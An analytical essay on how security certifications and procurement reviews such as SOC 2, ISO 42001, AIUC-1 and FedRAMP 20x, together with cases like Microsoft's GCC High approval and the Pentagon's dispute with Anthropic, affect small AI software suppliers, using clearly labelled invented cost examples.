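ISO published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management, in December 2023. To be certified, a company must identify the risks and effects of its AI systems, assign responsibility for them and monitor the results, and an outside auditor checks that it does. The standard does not set a maximum rate of false answers. It is closer to ISO 27001, the standard for information security management, than to a product test, so Redpen could pass with a well-run process even if its tutor were mediocre.

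The AI questions in the HECVAT add little to Redpen's costs, and a university can learn from the answers which risks Redpen has considered. But false answers to these questions are as hard to detect as false answers elsewhere on the form.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that appeared in 2025, goes further. It calls for outside testers to check regularly whether a product gives false answers, produces harmful output, can be manipulated or uses other software unsafely. The company behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also arranges insurance for AI agents. Unlike an accountant paid by the supplier, it therefore has a financial reason to care whether products that pass cause fewer losses. Its incentives are better than the accountant's but still mixed, because it also earns more if more companies adopt the standard.

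These standards address more relevant risks than SOC 2, but none has claims data comparable to that for Cyber Essentials, and it is too early to know whether certified AI products do less harm. If buyers add the standards to their existing reviews without dropping anything, Redpen's fixed cost will rise before anyone knows how much extra protection they provide.

### Tools that nobody has reviewed

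A review protects an institution only if its staff use the products that pass. Unapproved use was common before most companies had a policy on AI. In Microsoft and LinkedIn's *2024 Work Trend Index*, 78% of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. Some employers will have accepted this, and Microsoft sells an approved alternative, so the figure is an upper limit on unapproved use among those workers. University departments that buy cheap subscriptions on their own create the same problem.

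Suppose 1,000 classes want a writing tutor. In a year, a tool that an instructor picks without a review has a 4% chance of leaking a class's essays, and a reviewed tool has a 1% chance. (These figures are invented.)

| University's policy | Classes using a tutor | Expected leaks |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,000 | 40 |
| Quick review, which everyone follows | 1,000 | 10 |
| Review takes all year, and 30% of classes go around it | 300 | 12 |

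The slow review still prevents most of the leaks that would happen with no review. But it produces more leaks than the quick one, and 700 classes go without a tutor. In general, if a share u of classes goes around the review, the slow review does worse on leaks once

4%·u > 1%

which happens when more than a quarter of classes ignore it. A slower review might also be more thorough, but that does no good for a class that is using something else.

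The argument has limits. It assumes that staff will follow a quick review, but some won't, because they prefer a particular product or don't know that a review exists. A university can also block unapproved tools on its own network, though it can't stop an instructor from pasting essays into a chatbot at home. A leak from an approved system connected to every record could expose them all, while an employee who uses a personal account may expose one document.

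Slow reviews may also help a different set of incumbents, the companies behind well-known chatbots. An instructor who can't get approval for a specialised tutor will probably use one of those chatbots instead. By the time Redpen passes its review, the instructor may have spent a year building assignments around ChatGPT.

The Vercel breach shows how much damage one employee's choice can do. According to Reed, the employee had connected an AI tool from Context AI to a work account. Reed treats it as an example of a tool the employer need not have authorised. The connection used OAuth, which lets one service access another without sharing a password. Trend Micro (2026) found that attackers who had compromised Context AI could use that connection to get past Vercel's outer defences. They could then read some stored credentials that Vercel had not encrypted because its system did not class them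 as sensitive.

Requiring an administrator to approve every such connection is a sensible precaution, and it burdens suppliers much less than a 300-question form. But it might not have been enough here, because an administrator who trusted Context AI's certificates could well have approved the connection.

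## When a supplier is too widely used to refuse

FedRAMP approved a Microsoft product called GCC High in December 2024 even though FedRAMP's reviewers did not trust what Microsoft had told them about it. It did so largely because agencies already relied on the product.

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. It includes Exchange Online for email and Teams for calls and messages. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reconstructed the review in March 2026 from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. Several of those interviewed had plainly lost patience with Microsoft. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, did not answer questions about the product.

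### The GCC High review

The Justice Department vetted Microsoft's GCC High before FedRAMP did. An assessor paid by Microsoft tested the product, and the department's own staff reviewed it. In early 2020 the deputy chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, approved it, and she soon deployed it across the department. Her approval also put GCC High on FedRAMP's public Marketplace as "in process". FedRAMP began its own review that April, and agencies could use the product in the meantime.

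The reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moves between Microsoft's servers and where Microsoft encrypts it. Microsoft said this was too difficult for every service in the suite, so the reviewers suggested starting with email. Months later the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where it encrypts and decrypts data. The reviewers supplied a template, but Microsoft's diagrams still lacked the detail they wanted. Former reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely provided that detail.

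In the summer of 2023, Chinese hackers stole officials' email from GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had already approved. After a call with a White House official, Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's acting director, believed he had support to hold Microsoft to the same standard as everyone else. That October he ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again. His staff had held 18 technical sessions and spent 480 hours on the review. That is about twelve weeks' work for one person, so most of the review's three and a half years had been spent waiting.

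Microsoft objected, and the Justice Department took its side. At a meeting in December 2023, Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, argued that FedRAMP should accept the reviews that Justice and the assessor had already done. Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, sat beside him and criticised FedRAMP's work, according to two people who attended.

The Justice Department had its own reasons to want GCC High approved. Leaving it would have been expensive and technically difficult, and the department considered it an improvement on the government's old data centres. Rogers would also have had to answer for any serious breach of a product that FedRAMP had rejected. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says the hiring was unrelated to her decisions on GCC High.

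A new director, Pete Waterman, reopened the review in the summer of 2024 with a different team, which put the diagrams aside and examined other evidence but finished reviewing only Exchange Online and Teams. The team found problems with how Microsoft scanned for weaknesses and how quickly it fixed them, and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". It also noted in its summary that a refusal would affect several agencies already using the product. FedRAMP approved GCC High on December 26, 2024, on condition of continued oversight, and attached a report warning agencies of unknown risks.

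### The replies from Microsoft and its assessors

Bergin blamed FedRAMP for the trouble over the diagrams. "There was always something missing because there was no standard," he said. Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation, never received the second team's findings, and has met the conditions of its approval.

The complaint about standards is partly fair, because a supplier acting in good faith can't know when a drawing is detailed enough. But FedRAMP had provided a template, and two competitors had managed to supply the drawings. Microsoft also points out that it runs a much broader range of products than companies that started later. This reasonably explains the slow answers but does little to reassure a buyer, since a system that its own engineers struggle to map is probably also harder to protect.

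One former reviewer said that two assessors hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately told FedRAMP they couldn't get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would sign off on a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Coalfire declined to respond. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective plan. Kratos disagreed with the plan but gave some of its assessors more training. Bergin argued that if FedRAMP doubted the assessors it had accredited, it should have raised this with them rather than with Microsoft.

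### How use during review creates dependence

FedRAMP's decision may well have been right for the agencies by December 2024. Suppose GCC High is worth $1m more to an agency than the next best product, and its possible weaknesses cost the agency an expected $3m. (These figures are invented.) Before the agency adopts the product, refusal is clearly better. Four years later, moving all its email and files elsewhere would cost another $5m, so a refusal would cost the agency $6m to avoid a $3m loss. In general, refusal makes sense only if

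h > v + s

where h is the expected loss from the product's weaknesses, v is its advantage over the next best product, and s is the cost of leaving it. At the start s is close to zero. It grows with every month of use, even if the product becomes no safer. The costly mistake was therefore to let agencies adopt GCC High for years before anyone had settled whether it was secure.

In practice the comparison is more lopsided than in the example. Leaving causes certain and immediate disruption, but the reviewers could not estimate h. "We can't even quantify the unknowns," one of them told Justice officials. Someone weighing certain disruption against an unknown risk will often approve.

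Pressure also grew as use spread. Other agencies took Justice's approval as a sign that GCC High met federal standards. Microsoft sold it to defence contractors, including Boeing, as meeting the Pentagon's requirements. When the review stalled, some contractors worried that they were breaking the rules, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask what was happening.

A supplier in this position has less reason to hurry, because it gains customers while it waits. ProPublica does not show that Microsoft delayed on purpose, and Bergin complained to a Justice official that the delay was holding back sales. But reviewers can lose the power to refuse even if the supplier plans none of this.

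Dependent customers keep some influence. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain GCC, with American "digital escorts" watching their work. Microsoft had done the same in GCC High, but the security plan it gave the Justice Department for that system did not mention foreign engineers. The company says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. Public embarrassment quickly led Microsoft to end the practice in government systems, even though few agencies could have credibly threatened to leave.

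### Whether a small supplier would get the same treatment

Formally, the same rules applied to everyone. If an agency had sponsored Redpen, the agency could have used the writing tutor during FedRAMP's review. Redpen would have needed the revenue more than Microsoft did, to help pay for the wait. A ban on use during review would prevent dependence, but small firms could not afford a long review.

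Redpen, however, could hardly have become too widely used to refuse. An agency can remove a writing tutor with 500 users in a few weeks, so s stays small. Redpen would also have had to survive a review lasting four years and eight months, which would have cost about $8.4m in wages alone. Being told to start again after three and a half years would probably have put it out of business, and the Justice Department's chief information officer would not have argued on its behalf.

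FedRAMP was sometimes lenient with other suppliers too. Around 2020 GAO found that agencies' reviews were sometimes poor, and that FedRAMP had approved many products despite missing details. Conditional approvals were also fairly common. Some small suppliers may therefore have been approved with incomplete paperwork. GCC High was unusual because FedRAMP approved it even though two teams had examined it and neither could vouch for it. Nobody has documented a small supplier that received the same treatment, although journalists have less reason to look for one.

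### When one failure reaches many customers

A widely used supplier also exposes all its customers to the same mistake, as happened in the 2023 email theft. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and outside experts, reported in 2024 that the hackers had broken into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. According to ProPublica, the victims included the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China.

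The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key created in 2016, which let them forge the digital proof that a user had logged in. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's systems let it work for government ones too. Better passwords at the State Department would not have stopped them. The department discovered the theft itself, using detailed activity logs that it had paid Microsoft extra for. The board concluded that the theft was preventable and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

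Schools suffered a much larger breach in December 2024. PowerSchool sells the system in which thousands of districts keep grades, addresses and other student records. An intruder used a stolen login to enter the company's support portal, where a maintenance tool could reach the districts' databases. Federal prosecutors said the intruder demanded about $2.85m and threatened to release data on more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. PowerSchool paid a ransom, but several districts received new demands the following May. A 19-year-old college student later pleaded guilty.

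Each district chose PowerSchool separately, but separate decisions don't spread the risk if thousands of districts choose the same supplier. Suppose 1,000 districts each use a different supplier, and every supplier has a 1% chance of a breach each year. About ten districts would lose data in a typical year. If all 1,000 shared one supplier with the same 1% chance, the average would still be ten a year, but in most years no district would lose data, and about once a century all of them would.

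A breach that hits every district at once is probably worse than the average loss suggests, because districts would compete for the same investigators and lawyers, and none would have an unaffected neighbour to help it. A login to 1,000 districts is also worth far more to a thief than a login to one, so the chance of an attack is unlikely to stay at 1%. A district's security office has no reason to consider any of this, because its job is to decide whether the product is safe enough for that district.

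A serious argument for large suppliers is that they can spend far more on defence. In 2021 Microsoft promised to spend $20bn on security over five years, and much of that spending protects every customer. A large supplier can also repair a flaw for all its customers, whereas 1,000 small suppliers would each need to make their own repair. And it will usually still exist after a breach to notify people and help them recover, unlike a start-up such as AllHere.

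The two effects can be put in one condition. If a shared breach costs each customer k times as much as an isolated one, the large supplier is still the safer choice when

k·p_L < p_S

Here p_L and p_S are the large and small suppliers' yearly chances of a breach. If k is 3, the large supplier must be more than three times as safe. That is plausible for routine attacks, which a twelve-person company may not notice, but there are no good public figures for either probability.

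The email theft came two years after Microsoft's promise, so spending alone is not enough. Tony Sager, a former computer scientist at the National Security Agency (NSA), told ProPublica that Amazon and Google had built their clouds from the ground up, while Microsoft's was not designed to keep secure and insecure parts separate. All three companies are enormous, so the difference he describes is in design. A buyer worried about shared failures would learn more from how a supplier isolates its customers from one another than from how much it spends.

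### The government's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was also a leading supplier, and it had passed some of the most demanding reviews in government. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists them in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, Anthropic's model, Claude, gained FedRAMP High approval. A Pentagon agreement worth up to $200m followed in July.

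Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate surveillance by AI.

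On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated it as essential and compelled it to supply the model without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3, under two different laws.

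Anthropic challenged both designations and got opposite results.

| | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome | Judge Lin struck it down on August 27 | Judges upheld it 2–1 on September 25 |

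Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could not alter or shut down a model already running on Pentagon systems. The day after the designation, the Pentagon official who had written the case for it emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also blocked the ban on Anthropic across government and among contractors, but confirmed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

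The appeals court read the 2018 law more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't use an old version forever. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the judges also rejected the retaliation claim. They took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model would stop working during an operation.

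The Pentagon's better argument was therefore about dependence. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and filed a brief on the government's side, but his point is reasonable. An army can't easily plan around terms that a supplier may enforce in an emergency. However, this is a much stronger reason to buy from someone else than to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

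As of November 2026, the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic remains in force, but civilian agencies can still buy from the company. MeriTalk described the same split in April, when defence contractors could use Claude in other work but not in their work for the Pentagon. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's case page, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed several rulings since 2018 that favoured the executive.

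The Pentagon could refuse Anthropic partly because it had alternatives. Hegseth told the company he had "many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Replacing a model is also easier than replacing every employee's email, though it still takes time. In early March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was still under way on September 11, after that deadline had passed. Some officials apparently did not want to lose Anthropic. Lin cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April.

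The difference in authority also mattered. Conrad ran a small office that other departments could lobby, while Hegseth had the president's support and could give orders to his whole department. FedRAMP approved GCC High although its reviewers could not vouch for it, and the Pentagon excluded Claude although its reviewers had cleared it. Officials need some discretion to overrule reviewers, because no checklist covers every reason to distrust a supplier. But an approval is worth less to a supplier if an official can cancel it over something the review never examined.

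In the earlier invented example, Redpen needs about $4.2m of federal sales a year over three years to justify seeking approval. If there were a 20% chance at the end of each year that an official would shut it out, it could expect only 2.44 years of sales and would need about $4.5m a year. That increase is fairly small, but it assumes that Redpen keeps its other customers. After the February announcements, more than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company in alarm, and Anthropic estimated that the full ban could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

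In its request for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic could afford to fight in two courts at once, but a company of Redpen's size could not pay for months of litigation and would probably accept the demands.

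## Ways to vet suppliers without shutting out small ones

Suppliers of Redpen's size struggle with the cost and delay of a first approval, and few will ever be important enough for a defence secretary to ban. FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, is the largest attempt so far to reduce both the cost and the delay. Other remedies change who hosts the software, who pays the assessor, how much review a product needs, or how easily a buyer can leave.

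### Running tests in place of written plans

Under the older federal process, Redpen would describe in its security plan how it controls changes to its software, and an assessor would check once a year. Under FedRAMP 20x, it would instead provide continuous measurements called Key Security Indicators. In a preview of *Key Security Indicators*, FedRAMP told suppliers to record, for each indicator, a goal with clear pass and fail criteria, the systems or accounts it covers, and the automated process that checks them.

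Under one indicator in the current rules, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), a supplier should change software by installing a new recorded version wherever reasonable, not by editing the running system by hand. Redpen could write a script that compares the running system with the recorded version every hour and reports any difference. If an engineer made an unrecorded change in July, the script should catch it that day, while an audit the following March might miss it.

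Such a script is probably cheaper than an 800-page plan for a company that already works this way. Schellman, an assessment firm, calls machine-readable documents the biggest bottleneck for most suppliers converting from the older process. A newcomer must also produce those documents but has no old ones to convert.

The weakness is that the supplier has a lot of influence over what the tests measure. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* notes that the rules largely expect suppliers to define and justify their own security methods. If Redpen's script checks that nine databases use encryption, a tenth that Redpen left off the list could be unencrypted. An assessor should notice the omission, but that takes judgement, which automation was supposed to make less necessary. According to the consultancy Elevate's *FedRAMP 20X Assessment*, assessors under 20x now verify the evidence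 instead of giving a pass-or-fail verdict, and each agency decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The 2026 rules also reduce some of the yearly upkeep. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that suppliers used to have to report every security incident within an hour. The deadline now ranges from 15 minutes for serious incidents in the most sensitive class to one business day for trivial incidents in the lowest two. A twelve-person company can meet a one-business-day deadline much more easily than a one-hour deadline that also applies overnight.

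Suppliers also used to have to give 30 days' notice of any significant change. Routine changes now need no notice, and suppliers can report a middle category of changes within ten business days after completing them. Only changes that bring substantial new security risks require advance notice. This should help an AI company whose underlying model changes several times a year. However, the categories cover changes likely to affect security or privacy, so a supplier may not have to tell agencies about a new model that only gives worse writing advice.

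### Approval in stages

The other main change is that 20x drops the sponsor rule. FedRAMP handles applications itself and requires no agency contract. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Type* calls 20x the "fastest, cheapest, and best way" to bring a commercial cloud service into the federal market if the service runs on infrastructure FedRAMP has already certified. Redpen, which rents from a cloud host, could meet that condition.

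The new rules sort certifications into four classes. The opening dates below come from FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) and a July post by FedRAMP (2026).

| Class | Generally adequate for | Availability under 20x |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pilots, testing and very low-risk uses | Since August 3, 2026 |
| B | Most low-impact systems | Since August 31, 2026 |
| C | Most low- and moderate-impact systems | Since August 31, 2026 |
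| D | Most systems at any impact level, except classified ones | Pilot planned for late 2026, general opening for early 2027 |

A FedRAMP class shows how much evidence a supplier has agreed to provide, and FedRAMP warns agencies not to assume that Class C is safer than Class B. A company with excellent security may stop at Class B because it doesn't want to pay for more reporting.

Class A is the most useful class for Redpen. A supplier can apply with a SOC 2 Type 2 report, which the university and the insurer are likely to want anyway, so Redpen can now use one report in all three markets. Once a federal customer is using the service, the supplier has twelve months to begin moving to a higher class. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* advises most newcomers to start with Class A and to spend more only as agencies show interest.

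Paying in stages can change the decision to enter even if the total cost stays the same. Suppose Class A costs F₁ = $100,000, moving up to Class C costs another F₂ = $1.9m, and Redpen has a one-in-four chance (q) of finding a federal customer. (These figures are invented.) If V is the profit from that customer and those that follow, after upkeep, entering in stages pays when

V ≥ F₂ + F₁/q

which comes to $2.3m. If Redpen had to spend the whole $2m before knowing whether anyone would buy, V would have to be at least $8m. The sponsor rule used to protect suppliers from that gamble, but only those that could find a sponsor.

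The risk is that the first check could be less reliable. In FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* (2026), officials acknowledged concerns about the reliability of SOC 2 audits but accepted the reports because they intend Class A only for low-stakes pilots. That is sensible while a pilot stays small, but a popular one could spread through government before its review is finished, as GCC High did. The deadline helps, but it only requires the supplier to begin moving up from Class A within a year.

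Some suppliers had nearly finished the older process when their sponsors dropped out during the government's contract cuts. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Path* describes a way for them to apply without a sponsor until June 11, 2027, when FedRAMP will also stop accepting new applications under the older process.

### Who has got through

The first 20x pilot drew 27 submissions and produced 13 approvals by September 2025. The full programme was still small a year later, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026). Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, had just become the first company to earn a Class C certification under the complete rules. Seven products held Class A, and none yet held a full Class B. About 26 more had pilot certifications at Class B or C, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini for Government and Filevine, which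 makes legal software. Nearly 100 had begun the process.

For comparison, FedRAMP (2026) tested the security contacts of about 660 certified services in July, so the new route accounted for roughly one in twenty. More than 17 months passed between the announcement of 20x and its first Class A certification. Much of that time went into writing and testing the rules, so the next hundred applications will better show how long a company has to wait.

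Only the companies that have paid for 20x know what it costs. The law requires FedRAMP to review assessment costs regularly, and in January 2026 it proposed making suppliers and assessors report them. In *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs*, FedRAMP admitted that it had "no insight" into what assessors charge. Most of the thirty commenters objected that the prices were private business, and some warned that companies might falsify them. FedRAMP withdrew the plan in February in its *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026).

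A week later FedRAMP (2026) also abandoned a proposal to list prices on its Marketplace. Nearly all the agencies that commented had liked the idea, but nearly all the companies had concerns. Keeping prices secret probably hurts Redpen more than Cisco, which has bought many assessments and can recognize a fair quote. Companies reasonably objected that one supplier's cost is a poor guide to another's, but FedRAMP could have addressed this by publishing ranges for each class and size of firm.

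FedRAMP doesn't appear to have published what share of the firms under 20x are small either. The participants are a mix. Anthropic and Cisco are among those whose approvals are in progress, while the first three companies in the pilot for moderate-level approval included Meridian, which makes training software. FedRAMP (2025) said that Meridian's small compliance team and simple product let it move very fast. Another of the three, Paramify, sells software that helps other companies through FedRAMP, so its own approval also advertises its product.

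It is also getting harder to see which approved products agencies use. In July the Marketplace stopped showing how many agencies had reused each approval, according to FedRAMP's changelog (2026). Officials said in November that pilot products were already widely used but that they lacked the data to show it. Without such figures, researchers can't tell whether a small supplier's certification led to any sales.

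### The AI priority list

In August 2025, FedRAMP opened a priority list that sped up entry for companies that agencies already knew. To qualify, a product needed either demand from five major agencies or a recommendation from the council of agency chief information officers, and ChatGPT Enterprise had both.

The demand rule has the same circularity as the old sponsor rule. Redpen once needed one agency to want a product its staff couldn't yet use, and for priority it would need five. Expressing demand takes an agency far less effort than sponsoring a product, but all five agencies must first have heard of it. The council's recommendation could in principle help an obscure supplier with an excellent tool, but the council asked for general chatbots that federal workers would use every day, which excludes most specialised products.

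Besides moving prioritized services up the queue, FedRAMP promised their suppliers extra help before submission and support afterwards to encourage agencies to adopt the product. By December 2025 three services had qualified, and FedRAMP planned to assess them itself, which it had never done before. That presumably spared their suppliers the assessor's fee, even though they were the ones best able to pay for a review. The fee averaged $500,000 among the four suppliers that FedRAMP's director interviewed in 2016.

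There is a good argument for first reviewing the products that will serve the most people. If reviewers have time for only one product this month, reviewing one that will serve 500,000 workers does more good than reviewing one that will serve 500. Those 500,000 workers may be pasting documents into personal accounts while they wait. Priority review also increased competition among the largest suppliers by helping OpenAI challenge Microsoft.

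Prioritising some products made other applicants wait longer. GSA said at the launch that the intense focus would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects. Even the prioritised products took longer than planned. OpenAI expected its first, low-level approval by early November 2025, but in December FedRAMP expected it in January, partly because of a six-week government shutdown. OpenAI's moderate-level approval came on April 27, 2026, about eight months after the list opened, whereas suppliers under the older process had expected to wait two to three years.

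OpenAI's head start matters less now that anyone can apply under 20x. It could still matter at agencies that spent those months building their work around ChatGPT.

### Two dozen people and $10m

FedRAMP has sped up even as its staff and budget have shrunk. In March 2026 ProPublica reported that it had roughly two dozen employees left after cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, and a yearly budget of $10m, the lowest in a decade. With about 660 services, FedRAMP has around $15,000 a year and less than two weeks of one employee's time for each. It wants to certify thousands, and with 3,000 services on the same budget it would have about $3,300 a year for each.

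People who have worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that it is now little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. That is a change of purpose from the White House's 2024 guidance, which called for an expert programme that could analyse and validate suppliers' claims. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write that guidance, said the public doesn't expect FedRAMP to call itself "just a paper-pusher" after a security failure.

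ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff to use the information, which makes GSA's position harder to defend. Under 20x, the supplier designs its tests, the assessor confirms that they work as described, and FedRAMP checks that the evidence is sufficient. All three can do their jobs properly without deciding whether the product is safe, which leaves that decision to an overworked official at the agency. In the preview of the new rules, FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) let that official ask questions about the evidence but required special approval to add security requirements.

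Some evidence counts against the "rubber stamp" label. Only about half of the submissions to the first 20x pilot had led to approval by September 2025, though some of the rest were probably still waiting. FedRAMP has also begun to enforce simple rules. After the July test of security contacts, it threatened to revoke the certifications of ten services whose suppliers had not answered repeated messages. Well-known suppliers were not exempt, as the ten included products from Accenture's federal arm, Forcepoint and CGI Federal. However, checking whether a supplier answers email takes little effort. Checking whether a complicated product encrypts its data properly is much harder, and reviewers spent hundreds of hours on this question for GCC High without getting an answer.

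Slower, more expensive reviews didn't keep GCC High out either. The case for 20x is strongest where software can read the evidence and alert someone when a protection fails. It is much weaker for large, old systems that only an expert can understand, and FedRAMP hasn't shown that two dozen people can provide that expertise for Class D.

### Renting an approved environment

Redpen could also rent space in a cloud environment that already has federal approval. Knox Systems runs such environments and lets start-ups install their software in them. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the government, offers a similar service called FedStart. The host supplies the network, the monitoring and much of the paperwork, and the start-up inherits the controls that come with them.

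Knox Systems' *Why There Are Only 400 FedRAMP Authorized Services* advertises that on the first day, customers inherit more than 80% of the controls needed for a moderate-level approval. Coalfire estimated that a product on an ordinary approved cloud would inherit 20% to 30%. Knox also promises "in process" status in as little as 90 days without an agency sponsor, although a product with that status still has to earn approval.

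These are sales claims, but dozens of companies have announced approvals through Knox. Some, like the legal AI company Harvey, could have afforded their own approval. Others are much less well known, such as AidFinder, which makes software for disaster recovery. So far, these announcements are better evidence that small suppliers are getting into the federal market than anything FedRAMP has published about 20x.

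Public prices are scarce. Knox puts the traditional route at $2m to $4m or more but doesn't list its own fee beside that figure. A start-up won't pay more to rent an approval than to earn one, which sets a rough ceiling on the fee. With Redpen's invented costs of $5m over three years, the ceiling is about $1.7m a year. If the host charged $500,000 a year and Redpen had no other review costs, it would break even on $1.25m of federal sales a year, compared with $4.2m if it sought approval alone.

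The host may later raise its fee, because once Redpen has moved its software and federal customers into the host's environment, leaving means rebuilding elsewhere and possibly going through review again. Cheaper direct approval would limit the increase. If 20x cut the three-year cost of Redpen's own approval to $1m, the most the host could charge would fall to about $330,000 a year, plus Redpen's cost of moving. A start-up that rents from a host could therefore benefit from 20x even if it never applies.

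Tenants are also exposed to the host's failures. After reports of a security incident at RapidFort, another technology company, Knox said it had found no evidence of harm to itself or its customers. Any harm could have reached many certified products at once. A dispute between the host and the government, like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, could shut out companies that had no part in it. Palantir's tenants have an extra worry because their host also sells software to the same agencies.

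### Assigning the auditor and paying from a central fund

Cheaper access doesn't make an auditor's report more reliable when the supplier chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on how to fix that comes from factory pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants had to undergo yearly environmental audits, and they normally hired the auditors themselves. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the state regulator changed four things:

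- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- independent engineers repeated a sample of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeated measurements put the true share at 59%. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The more honest audits also led plants to cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

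The repeated checks may be the most useful part to apply to SOC 2 reports. In the earlier example, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being caught, only an $800,000 loss would make honesty more profitable than cheating. If a central body re-examined one report in five and caught every bad one, a $40,000 loss would be enough, and even a small audit firm has that much to lose. At $10,000 each, the re-examinations would add an average of $2,000 to the cost of a report.

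Random assignment would also spare Redpen the expense of a famous auditor. If nobody could choose an auditor, a report from an unfamiliar firm would be worth as much as one from a well-known firm. Redpen could not shop around for a low price, but a central fund could charge small suppliers less.

A second engineer can repeat a reading taken at a chimney, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a company's access controls are adequate, so repeated checks would work better on the automated tests in 20x than on an auditor's general opinion. The experiment changed four things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment would work without the other three.

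FedRAMP has taken smaller steps that still leave assessors paid by their clients. It used to encourage assessors to tell it privately about problems they didn't want to raise with those clients, but GSA now says they should put such problems in a formal finding. Assessors must also complete at least two assessments every two years to keep their recognition.

### Matching the review to the risk

A writing tool that handles anonymous practice essays doesn't need the same review as one connected to every student record. FedRAMP uses classes to match the review to the risk, and some universities assess a product's risk before deciding how closely to review it.

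A buyer can estimate when a review is worth its cost. Suppose a $10,000 review lowers the chance of a breach by one percentage point in each year of a three-year contract. The review prevents an expected loss of about 3% of the cost of a breach, so it is worth doing if a breach would cost more than about $333,000. A leak of practice essays without names would cost far less than that, while a leak of medical or disciplinary records could cost far more.

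The depth of a review should depend on the data involved and what the product can do with it, and much less on the supplier's size. Exempting small companies would leave students exposed to the same harm from a breach. A lighter review for low-risk products would be open to both Redpen and Microsoft, but it would help Redpen more because the fixed cost of a review takes a larger share of its revenue. It would also reward Redpen for making its product safer. Redpen can qualify for a shorter review by deleting drafts after a day and never collecting names, and those measures benefit students more than fifty additional questionnaire answers would.

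For the lightest tier, a university could accept a cheap certificate of basic security controls, like Britain's Cyber Essentials, together with a privacy agreement that other institutions have already signed.

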